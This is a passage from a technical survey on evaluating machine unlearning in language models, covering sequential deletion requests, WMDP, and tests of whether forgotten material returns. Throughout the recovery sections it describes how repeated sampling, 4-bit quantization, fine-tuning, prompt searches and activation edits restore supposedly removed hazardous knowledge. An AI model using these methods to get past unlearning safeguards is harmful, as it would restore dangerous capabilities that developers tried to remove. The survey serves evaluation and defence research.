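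They compare the unlearned model with a retrained one. Let $F$ be the geometric mean of the unlearned model's answer probability, ROUGE-L and token accuracy on the forget set, and $F_R$ the same quantity for the retrained model. The forgetting score is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \left|\frac{F}{F_R} - 1\right|\right)$$

If $F_R$ is 0.4, an unlearned model with $F$ = 0.6 scores 0.5 and one with $F$ = 0.1 scores 0.25, so over-unlearning also lowers the score. The utility score applies the same formula to the retain set. The table gives both scores for Llama-3-8B, with the forgetting score first. O3 stores its changes in small add-ons to the weights and uses a detector to decide when to activate them. FIT is the paper's own method.

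| Method | After 60 requests | After 180 | After 300 | MMLU after 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 24.4 |
| Gradient difference | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.55 / 0.48 | 62.2 |
| NPO | 0.25 / 0.28 | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 58.4 |
| NPO with KL constraint | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 61.2 |
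| O3 | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.64 / 0.63 | not tested |
| FIT | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.72 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 65.6 |

The ranking of methods depends on the number of requests. O3 leads after 60 requests and FIT after 300. Gradient difference recovers from near zero, perhaps because continued training on retain data repairs some of the early damage. A method can also collapse later in the sequence. On the larger Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent's forgetting score fell from 0.62 after 60 requests to 0.27 after 120 and zero after 180.

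Much of the decline in utility doesn't show up on general exams such as MMLU. After 300 requests, FIT's MMLU score is within half a point of the retrained model's, but its utility score on the retain set fell from 0.88 at the 60th request to 0.71 at the 300th.

Overlap between requests is one likely cause of the damage. Xu and colleagues argue that similar texts repeatedly lower the probability of the same common words until the model can no longer use them. FIT therefore skips passages that resemble earlier requests, unless a second test shows that they contain something new. The second test is needed because two nearly identical sentences can name different people. After 60 requests, FIT's forgetting score was 0.90 with this filter and 0.65 without it. Xu and colleagues also warn that an attacker could flood the model with requests to make it collapse.

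Overlap between requests can also make a test too easy. *ICCU* treats TOFU's sets of 2, 10 and 20 authors as three successive requests, but the sets are nested, so each later request includes the earlier authors again. The sequence therefore can't show whether the model would have started to regain knowledge of those authors without the repeated requests.

Forgotten information can return as a model handles further unlearning requests. In the three-request sequences of *Forgetting-MarI* (2025), one of which removes Harry Potter characters in turn, a baseline that combines gradient ascent with a KL constraint tended to relearn what it had already forgotten. *ICU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images as well as text, runs up to 100 tasks and found that forgotten information can re-emerge in long sequences. Unlike MUSE's sustainability test, it measures this rebound directly.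 *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which also studies models that process images and text, found a gradual loss of retained knowledge over just five requests.

### What WMDP offers

WMDP doesn't specify the size of a request or the order of requests. *ICCU* turns WMDP's separate biology, cybersecurity and chemistry questions into three successive requests, in that order. After all three, *ICCU*'s filter refused 93% to 97% of the questions in each subject and about 3% of MMLU. *ICCU* only adds refusal rules to a list and never changes the weights, so the order can't affect the final list. Its results are therefore not evidence about methods that change the weights repeatedly.

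The amount of text in WMDP's documents also does not measure how much a model has to forget. *SHRED* (2026) searched the documents for long keywords from the right answers. It found at least one keyword for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. Doubling the number of documents might therefore add little of the knowledge the questions test.

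PCH doesn't fill the gap, because the texts in its "harmful" category are things like rumours, and forgetting those is quite different from forgetting how to enhance a virus.

A developer could still need to remove hazardous knowledge in stages, for example if experts identify a new dangerous technique after a model's release. Testing this would require separate documents and questions for each topic. Splitting WMDP's 1,273 biology questions into five equal topics would leave about 255 per topic. For a model that guesses, the margin of error on each topic's score would be about 5 percentage points, so the test could detect a large return of removed knowledge but not a small one.

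The test would also need a reference model, since there is no retrained one. The best substitute is probably a model that had all the topics removed at once by the same method. Running the topics in at least two orders would also matter, because the retain data for one request can undo an earlier one. For example, a developer who used WMDP's harmless biology papers to protect general knowledge while removing cybersecurity knowledge might bring back some of the hazardous biology removed earlier.

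### A minimum procedure for reporting

In their survey, Xu and colleagues recommend fixing the order and overlap of requests in comparisons and retesting earlier targets. The invented example below shows why retesting matters. Each figure is the percentage of the original knowledge about a person that remains.

| | Alice | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| After request 1 | 8 | – | – |
| After request 2 | 15 | 9 | – |
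| After request 3 | 31 | 14 | 7 |

A paper that tested only the latest request would report 7%. The average over all three people is 17%, which still hides the fact that almost a third of the knowledge about Alice is back. An evaluator can avoid both mistakes as follows:

1. Give the size of each request in people, works or topics, as well as in tokens and test questions. State the number of training updates. For TOFU, report the gap $D$ alongside the p-value, and compare p-values only between forget sets of the same size.

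2. State whether the method removed everything in one batch or in sequence, and list the requests in order. Run at least one other order, and compare the final model with one that forgot the same material in a single batch.

3. Describe the overlap between requests, including any nested forget sets. State which retain data the method used at each step, and confirm that it contained nothing from earlier requests.

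4. After every request, test all earlier requests separately, along with utility and neighbouring knowledge. A sequence of 4 requests needs 10 such forget tests, but one of 300 would need 45,150. For long sequences, test at regular intervals, and each time include the first request, the latest one and a random sample of the others.

5. Report the largest return of knowledge and the request after which utility first fell below an acceptable level. Choose that level before the run.

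## Testing whether forgotten material comes back

The tests described so far evaluate an unlearned model as the developer left it. But a user may ask the same question a hundred times, and anyone who has the weights can compress the model, train it further or inspect its internal activations. Recovery tests measure how much of the forgotten material comes back in these cases.

### What the benchmarks checked at release

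TOFU and MUSE originally included no active recovery test. RWKU included nine kinds of adversarial questions, but these change only the prompt, so they can miss knowledge that returns when someone changes the model itself.

The WMDP paper reports two attempts to recover knowledge from models unlearned with RMU. The first used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the right option from a model's activations. After training on half of the questions, the probes did only slightly better than guessing on the other half. The second was an automated search for a string of characters that would make Yi-34B answer a hazardous question, tried on one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

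Neither result is strong evidence that the knowledge is gone. A linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. The search was also tried on only two questions. If they were chosen at random, a search that works on half of all questions would still fail on both a quarter of the time.

In a third experiment, however, reported in the paper's appendix, further training restored the cybersecurity score of a model unlearned with CUT, RMU's predecessor. The text says that this training used the harmless computer science documents, but the figure's caption says it used the hazardous ones, which would make the recovery much less surprising. The WMDP paper treats such training as outside its scope, because a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning just before deployment. It acknowledges that anyone can easily put the knowledge back into a model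 with public weights.

### Who could do what

The four main kinds of recovery test need different access to the model.

| Test | Who could do the same | What counts as a return |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling many answers | Any user | At least one answer contains the material |
| Storing the weights at lower precision | Anyone with the weights, including a company saving memory | The compressed model does better on the forget questions |
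| Further training | Anyone with the weights or a fine-tuning service | The score rises more than the new training text can explain |
| Reading activations or probabilities | Mostly people with the weights | The right answer is detectable although the model doesn't write it |

The first test matters most if people can use the model only through a chat window, but all four matter if its weights are public.

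### Sampling many answers

Most benchmark scores come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives the same answer every time. Deployed models usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so they will still occasionally output a fact that has a low probability.

Reisizadeh and colleagues measure this with Leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ answers:

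$$\text{Leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\Big]$$

Here $S_j$ is the score of answer $j$, from 0 for no leak to 1 for a complete leak. Suppose each answer to a question has a 2% chance of leaking the fact. The chance of at least one leak in 128 independent answers is then $1 - 0.98^{128}$, or about 92%.

An average of 2% over a whole benchmark doesn't imply the same result. If 2% of the questions leak every time and the rest never do, Leak@128 is also 2%. The evaluator therefore has to sample each question repeatedly. Reisizadeh and colleagues generated 200 answers per question and calculated how likely a random batch of $k$ would be to contain a leak. If $c$ of the 200 answers leak, the estimate is

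$$1 - \binom{200-c}{k}\Big/\binom{200}{k}$$

If one of 200 answers leaks, Leak@128 is 128/200, or 0.64, so the measure is very sensitive to scoring mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless answers would give a model that leaked nothing a Leak@128 of about 0.47.

The researchers tested Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU with 20 authors to forget, and counted a response as a leak if it implied the correct answer. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO, unrelated to the BLUR benchmark. RULE, the paper's own method, samples the model's answers during unlearning and adds the leaking ones to the forget set.

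| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained model | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE with gradient difference | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

The retrained model had no training data about these authors, yet it gives the right answer at least once in 128 tries for 62% of the questions. Many of the answers are probably easy to guess, since a model that keeps naming genres will eventually name the right one. Unlearned models should therefore be judged by how far they score above the retrained one. If we set the retrained model to 0% and the target model to 100%, NPO rises from 31% with one answer to 47% with 128, and gradient difference rises from 77% to 81%. Repeated sampling does reveal more remaining knowledge,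 but most of the steep rise in the raw scores also occurs in the retrained model.

Reisizadeh and colleagues treat RULE's near-zero score as a success. For a privacy deletion, a score so far below the retrained model's is over-unlearning.

NPO leaked at nearly the same rate with greedy decoding (19.0% of questions) as with sampling (20.5% of answers), so averaging over the sampled answers would have hidden a change in its behaviour. With sampling, it leaked in 10.7% of the answers to questions that had seemed safe under greedy decoding, and less often on the questions where it had leaked before.

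Measured leakage also depends on the sampling settings. On TOFU, sampling more answers barely increased leakage when the model could choose only from the most probable tokens that together made up 20% of the probability. Allowing the whole vocabulary made much more difference than raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities. A Leak@k figure is therefore hard to interpret without both settings.

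Reisizadeh and colleagues scored short answers on MUSE's news articles by ROUGE-L recall. With one answer, NPO scored 0.23 and gradient difference 0.22, compared with 0.38 for the target model. With 128 answers, the two methods reached 0.94 and 0.93, close to the target model's 0.97. The best of the other methods, RULE with NPO, reached 0.68.

Guessing also produces some correct answers. One question asks which number will replace 666 on a Polish bus route to Hel. The retrained model never saw the article, but the most revealing of its 64 answers gave the right number, 669. The recall score also gives full credit if the right words appear anywhere in an answer, so longer answers have more chances to be counted as right.

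On WMDP's biology questions, RMU's multiple-choice score rose with the number of answers sampled, but this would happen even if the model knew nothing, because random guessing has a 90% chance of hitting the right letter within eight tries. A test without options is more informative. On that test, RMU leaked more with repeated sampling when the settings allowed varied answers, but hardly at all when they didn't. The NPO model withstood repeated sampling because it could hardly answer at all. Its multiple-choice score stayed at 26% however often it answered, and its written answers were gibberish. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, the model chose it 94% of the time.

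### Storing the weights at lower precision

Companies often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, which is called quantization. With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 levels. Suppose the levels are 0.1 apart, a weight in the target model is 0.52, and unlearning lowers it to 0.47. Both values round to 0.5, so quantization erases the effect of unlearning on that weight. Methods that change the weights only slightly, perhaps to protect the model's other abilities, are the most likely to be undone this way.

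Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that lowering a model's numerical precision could bring back part of the knowledge it had unlearned on MUSE. This can happen without an attack. A developer who tests the full-precision model but releases a lower-precision copy may release knowledge that appeared to be gone in testing.

Storing an unlearned model in 4 bits doesn't always bring back forgotten material. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a postcode and a social insurance number. They measured forgetting by the error in the model's answers, from 0 for a perfect answer to 1. Storing the unlearned models in 4 bits reduced the error on years of birth and insurance numbers by at most 0.03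 for any of the four methods in this test.

They attribute the difference from the MUSE results to the kind of information, since a postcode is a fixed string that nobody can work out from related facts. Larger changes to the weights could also explain it, because rounding undoes only small changes. Either way, the practical advice is to test the exact version of the model that people will use.

### Training the model further

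Relearning means training an unlearned model further to see how fast the removed knowledge returns. If the new training text contains the answers, a rising score is little evidence that the model had retained them. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses text that is only loosely related to the test questions and does not answer them.

In one test on TOFU, researchers used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 forget ten authors. For each author, they removed every question mentioning one book from the relearning data, then tested whether the model could name that book. In one example, the model had learned that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti wrote "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". After unlearning, the model gave a made-up title, but after relearning with only the first book, it named the second again.

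They did the same with Harry Potter, using a version of Llama-2-7B unlearned by the Who's Harry Potter method. They removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from the relearning text, then tested whether the model could produce her name. On both data sets, more than 70% of attempts succeeded when the model had gone through only a little unlearning, and fewer succeeded after more unlearning. More relearning didn't always help, and on TOFU the success rate fell after about 40 relearning steps.

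The TOFU result is the more convincing of the two. Nobody could guess an invented title from the author's other books, so the information must have remained in the weights. In another experiment, an unlearned model recited passages from the Harry Potter novels again after it was fine-tuned on general descriptions of the main characters, which GPT-4 had written without any text from the novels. A model with a low verbatim score may therefore start reproducing a publisher's text again after a customer fine-tunes it on harmless data.

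For WMDP, Hu, Fu and colleagues trained unlearned models on general paragraphs from public articles related to 15 of the questions. They then asked 70 questions without options and had GPT-4 rate the answers. These are the average ratings for Zephyr-7B, which scored 5.92 before unlearning:

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.20 |
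| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 |

In each case, more than 80% of the lost rating returned. But a rating of 1 often meant that the model wrote gibberish, and training on any ordinary text may make a model fluent again. Some of the gain could therefore come from restored fluency rather than recovered knowledge of virology. Grading only whether the answers were correct would separate the two more clearly.

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2024) avoided this problem by measuring accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions. It compared RMU and NPO with ordinary refusal training. The next table gives cybersecurity accuracy in percent for some of its tests. The unprotected model scored 42.6%.

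| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery attempt | 27.7 | 32.7 | 33.5 |
| Reading predictions from intermediate layers | 30.0 | 29.6 | 39.2 |
| Automated prompt search | 35.3 | 37.0 | 36.7 |
| Deleting part of the network | 41.8 | 33.1 | 33.6 |
| Fine-tuning on five forget samples | 41.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

Fine-tuning restored 94% of the accuracy lost to RMU, 74% of that lost to NPO and 71% of that lost to refusal training. Five samples can't teach a model the answers to almost 2,000 varied questions, so most of the recovered knowledge must already have been in the weights. General ability did not improve either, as the RMU model's MMLU score fell from 57.1% to 56.6%. The table reports the best fine-tuning run, so its figures slightly overstate the recovery from a typical run.

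These results weaken the original case for unlearning hazardous knowledge, which was that a jailbreak could not reveal what the model no longer knew. The prompt search restored about half of the accuracy that RMU had removed, even though it changes only the prompt. The WMDP paper's own search had failed on two questions. After fine-tuning, the two unlearned models were no safer in cybersecurity than the model that had only been trained to refuse.

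### Telling recovery from new learning

A model that never had the knowledge also learns from further training, so an evaluator has to train a control in the same way. Suppose an unlearned model's score on forget questions rises from 10% to 50%, and a retrained model's rises from 10% to 35% on the same text with the same number of steps. New learning can explain 25 of the 40 points, and only the other 15 suggest that the unlearned model had kept something. In symbols, the evidence of remaining knowledge is

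$$(u' - u) - (c' - c)$$

where $u$ and $c$ are the scores of the unlearned model and the control before the extra training, and $u'$ and $c'$ are the scores afterwards. Stopping both models at several points is better than comparing them only at the end, because enough training will bring any model to a high score.

WMDP has no retrained model that can serve as the control, as TOFU and MUSE do, so evaluators have to rely on indirect evidence. Hu, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned on text that lacked the answers, and Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned on too few samples to teach them. A third option is to fine-tune on an unrelated subject. The forum post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes doing this to six unlearned models with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. WMDP accuracy rose for five of them, although the problems contain no hazardous facts.

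Even a recovery test that uses unrelated text can mislead if unlearning has damaged the model. In the same experiment, the gradient-difference model also improved on MMLU, so it may simply have become better at answering questions. An evaluator should report general ability before and after every recovery test. If general ability rises along with the hazardous score, the evaluator can't tell whether the model recovered the knowledge or regained general skills.

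### Reading activations and probabilities

Hu, Tian and colleagues looked for private details in the probabilities that an unlearned model assigns to possible answers. Methods such as gradient ascent lower the probability of the right answer. If it falls below the probability of every alternative, its unusually low value reveals which answer is right.

In their most striking result, gradient ascent with a KL constraint seemed to remove the postcodes completely, and the model wrote strings of digits when asked for one. The probability test then scored up to 97% at recovering the postcodes, but the score counts matching characters, so it probably means 97% of the characters rather than 97% of complete postcodes. The forget set for this test covered only five people.

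Hu, Tian and colleagues ran the same test on a control model, retrained without the forgotten records. Its error did not change for postcodes and insurance numbers, and it moved only slightly, around the level of chance, for the other two attributes. This makes the finding much more credible, because it means the test recovered information that the unlearned models had kept, not information that anyone could have guessed.

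For "I don't know" training, the researchers looked for the most probable valid answer instead. This cut the error on birth years from 0.82 to 0.03, so the model had learned to decline the question but had kept nearly all of the dates. NPO did better, since its probabilities revealed little directly, but a wider search still came closer to the right postcode than random guesses did. Across training settings, the models that best resisted recovery tended to lose more general usefulness.

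This test is unnecessary for methods that don't change the weights, such as prompt filters or decoding rules, because anyone with the weights can remove the filter or rule and get the original model back.

Finding knowledge inside a model is strong evidence that it remains, but failing to find it is much weaker evidence that it is gone. WMDP's linear probes found almost nothing in RMU models. In tests by Łucki and colleagues, reading RMU's intermediate layers raised accuracy by only 2.3 points, while fine-tuning raised it by 14.

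Changing the activations can also break a model. When Łucki and colleagues removed selected directions from the activations, RMU's cybersecurity accuracy returned to 41.6%, but the NPO model fell to chance accuracy on both WMDP and MMLU. Removing only the direction at layer 15 left NPO's MMLU score at about 55% and raised its cybersecurity accuracy slightly, from 32.7% to 35.0%. The forum post reports that a similar test closed 64% of the gap for NPO on WMDP, but the model's written answers had degenerated, so it is hard to count this as recovered knowledge.

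### Comparing the three settings

Most recovery results for privacy, copyright and hazardous knowledge can't be compared directly.

| Test | Privacy | Copyright | Hazardous knowledge | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | TOFU | MUSE News | WMDP biology | Model and scoring |
| Relearning from related text | TOFU | Harry Potter | WMDP | Model, method and scoring |
| Lower precision | Invented personal records | MUSE | – | Data and training |

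Repeated sampling allows the closest comparison between benchmarks, because TOFU and MUSE both have Leak@k results for NPO and gradient difference with the same sampling settings. With 128 answers per question, NPO reaches 84% of the target model's score on TOFU and 97% on MUSE, and gradient difference reaches 94% and 96%. The percentages may be higher on MUSE because its news articles were harder to remove, or because its scoring was more lenient. MUSE's recall metric gave credit for any answer that contained the right words, while an answer on TOFU had to imply the correct one.

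*Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran the same seven recovery tests on TOFU, RWKU and Who's Harry Potter and scored them all by ROUGE-L recall. Most of the tests changed the prompt, for instance by adding related questions with their answers, and one altered the model's activations. The table gives the highest score from the seven tests.

| Unlearned model | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Best recovery test | Share of the loss that returned |
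|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, 30 people, "I don't know" training | 0.794 | 0.456 | 0.805 | All |
| TOFU, 10 authors, "I don't know" training | 0.732 | 0.212 | 0.317 | 20% |
| Who's Harry Potter | 0.973 | 0.568 | 0.779 | 52% |

The first two rows use the same method, tests and scoring, but their results are very different. On RWKU, an instruction to obey the user was enough to bring everything back. One possible reason is that the RWKU model learned about famous people from many documents in pretraining, while the TOFU model learned about its fictional authors only in fine-tuning. If so, recovery tests on TOFU would underestimate how much of a real person's data can return. The models also differ (Llama-3-8B for RWKU and Llama-2-7B for TOFU), so this comparison can't show whether that is the reason.

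The tests themselves can also raise scores. After unlearning 30 people with NPO, Llama-3-8B scored 0.941 on the activation test, compared with 0.794 before unlearning. A model can't recover more than it originally knew, so the test must have changed something else, such as the length of the answers. As with reworded questions, running the test on the target model too would show how much of the rise the test itself causes.

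## Checking that a metric measures forgetting

A score on forget questions can fall because the model has forgotten the answers, but also because it refuses, writes nonsense or has a filter that recognizes the questions. An evaluator can find out which of these a metric responds to by applying it to models whose training history is known. Maini and colleagues did this on a small scale for forget quality, and *OpenUnlearning* has since done it for 12 metrics.

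### Thirty models that know the facts and thirty that do not

The experiment uses 60 copies of Llama-3.2-1B and the 400 TOFU questions about 20 authors. Half the copies learned the facts about these authors and half did not. Within each half, the training data comes in three versions, so a metric cannot succeed just by detecting familiar wording.

| Version | Models that know the facts | Models that do not |
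|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 200 authors, original answers | Only the 180 retained authors |
| 2 | Paraphrased answers about the 20 authors | Wrong answers about the 20 authors |
| 3 | Biographies of the 20 authors | Biographies of real celebrities |

Five learning rates and two stopping points for each version give 30 models on each side. If $m(P)$ stands for a metric's scores on the models that know the facts and $m(N)$ for its scores on the others, then

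$$\text{Faithfulness} = \text{AUC}\big(m(P),\, m(N)\big)$$

A metric's AUC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen model with the knowledge higher than a randomly chosen model without it. There are 900 such pairs, so a metric with an AUC of 0.95 puts about 45 of them in the wrong order.

For each metric, the researchers also found the cut-off that classified the most models correctly. Unlearned models that score below the cut-off appear to have forgotten.

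### Stability under compression and relearning

A metric that separates the 60 models well can still give the wrong result for an unlearned model, which may store its knowledge in a form that neither group has. *OpenUnlearning* therefore adds two stress tests on unlearned models, drawn from about 400 made with eight methods. The tests include only models that kept at least 80% of their utility and whose metric scores indicated forgetting.

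One test stores the weights in 4 bits. The other trains the model for one pass on the whole forget set. That training supplies the answers, so a retrained model gets the same treatment as a control. Let $m$ be a score before the intervention and $m'$ the score after it, with higher scores meaning more knowledge. Then

$$Q = \min\left(\frac{m_{\text{unlearned}}}{m'_{\text{unlearned}}},\, 1\right) \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{m'_{\text{retrained}} - m_{\text{retrained}}}{m'_{\text{unlearned}} - m_{\text{unlearned}}},\, 1\right)$$

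where $Q$ is for 4-bit storage and $R$ for relearning. If 4-bit storage raises a model's score from 0.10 to 0.20, $Q$ is 0.5. If relearning raises the retrained model's score by 0.20 and the unlearned model's by 0.40, $R$ is also 0.5. (The *OpenUnlearning* paper prints the fraction in $Q$ the other way up, which would reward a metric for rising. The form here follows Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*.)

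The robustness score is the harmonic mean of $Q$ and $R$, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of robustness and faithfulness. A high score on one part should not make up for a low score on the other, because a metric that always gave the same number would be perfectly stable but useless.

### Results for 12 metrics

| Metric | Overall | Faithfulness | 4-bit storage | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
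| Extraction strength | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exact memorization | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| ROUGE, paraphrased | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference, ZLib | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
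| ROUGE after a jailbreak prompt | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Membership inference, Min-K% | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Membership inference, loss | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Membership inference, Min-K%++ | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

Extraction strength comes first overall. For an answer of $|y|$ tokens, it is

$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k}{|y|}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of tokens from the start of the answer that the model needs, along with the question, before it completes the rest exactly. A model that needs 5 tokens of a 20-token answer scores 0.75. Exact memorization is more lenient. It gives the model the correct text up to each point and counts how often its next token is right.

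Extraction strength probably does well because a model that never saw an answer can rarely finish it word for word, whereas stock phrases can raise its ROUGE score. An earlier comparison of four metrics, which *OpenUnlearning* cites, also favoured extraction strength. Papers define the term differently, so interpreting a published figure requires checking its definition. *EvoMU* (2026), for example, uses the name for the length-adjusted probability of the right answer when the model is given prompts designed to extract that answer.

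The truth ratio separates the two groups best, but it is much less stable under relearning. Three of the four membership-inference metrics have a faithfulness above 0.9, yet their scores often rise after the model is stored in 4-bit precision, even though this adds no information about the authors. A privacy result based only on membership inference is therefore fragile.

Small differences in the table mean little. With 30 models in each group, an AUC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.04 if the models are treated as independent. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because many of the models differ only in learning rate or stopping point.

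The results also don't cover two of the best-known scores, forget quality and PrivLeak. Forget quality compares two models' truth ratios, while the truth ratio in the table is *OpenUnlearning*'s own version, which measures knowledge. PrivLeak compares an unlearned model's membership-inference result with a retrained model's.

The most important limit is that the metrics were tested on only one model, with a billion parameters, and one task, forgetting 10% of TOFU's authors. *OpenUnlearning* acknowledges that the findings need testing on more tasks and methods. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) has since applied the design to models that process images as well as text. The table does not validate any metric for WMDP, where the knowledge comes from pretraining. WMDP's usual score, multiple-choice accuracy, was not among the 12 metrics tested.

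### A rerun with a different formula

The formula for $Q$ penalizes a metric only when its score rises. But 4-bit storage can also make a model write worse, which lowers ROUGE whatever the model knows, and the metric then gets full marks for stability. Lee, Kim and Jo count changes in both directions:

$$Q = 1 - \frac{|m' - m|}{|m'| + |m|}$$

A score that doubles and a score that halves now both give 0.67. The relearning formula was changed in a similar way, and the test was repeated on the same TOFU task and model size, with 150 unlearned models.

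| Metric | Overall, *OpenUnlearning* | Overall, Lee, Kim and Jo |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Exact memorization | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| ROUGE | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| ROUGE, paraphrased | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Membership inference, Min-K% | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Extraction strength still leads the original 12 metrics, so that result is fairly solid. The verdict on membership inference is less solid, because Min-K%'s score for 4-bit storage rose from 0.48 to 0.92. The new formula can't explain all of that rise, since a metric that doubled would still get only 0.67 under it. Part of the difference probably comes from the groups testing different unlearned models.

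Lee, Kim and Jo also propose their own metric, the Unlearning Depth Score, which uses the model's internal activations. They copy the retrained model's activations into the target model, one layer at a time, and measure how far the log-probability of the answer's key words drops. Then they do the same with the unlearned model's activations. If the retrained model's activations cause a drop of 2.0 and the unlearned model's cause a drop of 0.5, unlearning has erased a quarter of the knowledge at that layer. The final score is an average over layers and questions.

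They tested the score on models with partial knowledge, which is harder than distinguishing full knowledge from none. A model that had never seen 2 of the 20 authors should score about 0.10, and one that had never seen 10 of them should score about 0.50. The 1-billion-parameter models scored 0.15 and 0.50, and the 8-billion-parameter models scored 0.10 and 0.46.

The score came first in the rerun, at 0.95, but its designers ran the comparison. It requires a retrained model, so it can't be used with WMDP. It also caps each layer's result at complete erasure, so it can't detect over-unlearning. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) likewise recommends comparing a model's internals with those of a retrained model, but accepts that output scores are useful for measuring what an outsider can extract.

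### Passing a test without forgetting anything

A metric can work well on ordinary models and still fail when a developer finds a way to score well without removing the knowledge. The author-name filter that Thaker and colleagues wrote for TOFU is an extreme case, because the model behind it retained all the information it was meant to forget.

The filter would have failed TOFU's forget quality test. It gives any answer containing the author's name a probability of zero, which leaves the truth ratio undefined, and a retrained model would not respond with a fixed refusal. But a paper that reported only the share of forget questions left unanswered would have shown a near-perfect result.

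ECO's first classifier for WMDP was trained on questions rather than the documents that the benchmark supplies for unlearning, so it came to rely on the standard line before each question. Thaker and colleagues then trained a more careful classifier on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. With this classifier as a filter, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions was 31.7%, close to the 31.2% that RMU achieved by changing the weights. The filter was less effective on cybersecurity, where accuracy was 39.8%, compared with 28.2% for RMU.

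WMDP accuracy can't distinguish a filtered model from an unlearned one, even on questions held back from the filter's training. A filter trained on WMDP's documents instead of its questions did no better than chance on the multiple-choice questions, so the classifier depended heavily on question format. Thaker and colleagues recommend holding back whole question formats as well as individual questions.

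Testing a method on the same examples used for unlearning can also overstate how much a model has forgotten. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that, in models that process images and text, forgetting could look much stronger on those examples than on new pictures of the same things. The gap was smaller for text alone. Reusing the examples may be adequate when the target is an exact string, such as a credit card number, but not when it is a concept that can appear in many forms.

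### FADE and the choice of reference answer

Forget quality depends on the particular answers that TOFU supplies. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, propose a measure that uses the models' own answers instead. FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence) samples 100 answers per question from the retrained model and 100 from the unlearned model, and compares the probabilities that the two models give them:

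$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_R}\left[\log\frac{p_R(x \mid c)}{p_U(x \mid c)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_U}\left[\log\frac{p_U(x \mid c)}{p_R(x \mid c)}\right]$$

Here $c$ is the question, $p_R$ the retrained model's probability and $p_U$ the unlearned model's. Suppose only two answers are possible and the retrained model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. An unlearned model that gives them 0.7 and 0.3 has a FADE of 0.05, while one that gives them 0.2 and 0.8 has a FADE of 1.66. Two retrained models differ a little by chance, so Cho and colleagues compared three of them, trained with different random seeds, to find the lowest value that an unlearned model could realistically reach.

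None of the five methods they tested on Llama-3.1-8B came close to that value. With gradient ascent and gradient difference, FADE rose during unlearning. One question is about the profession of an author's father. The retrained model gave the answer "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" a probability of about 15%, and the answer was also likely under the other two retrained models. After preference training towards refusals, its probability was about one in a billion, and after the other methods it was lower still. A model that was never trained on facts about a person still makes plausible guesses, and these methods suppressed those guesses along with the true answer.

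The two measures disagree most on a method called IHL. When IHL was used to make a model forget 20 authors, the model had nearly ideal forget quality and good utility, but it answered the question about the father by repeating the word "the". Maini and colleagues had warned that gibberish might pass their test.

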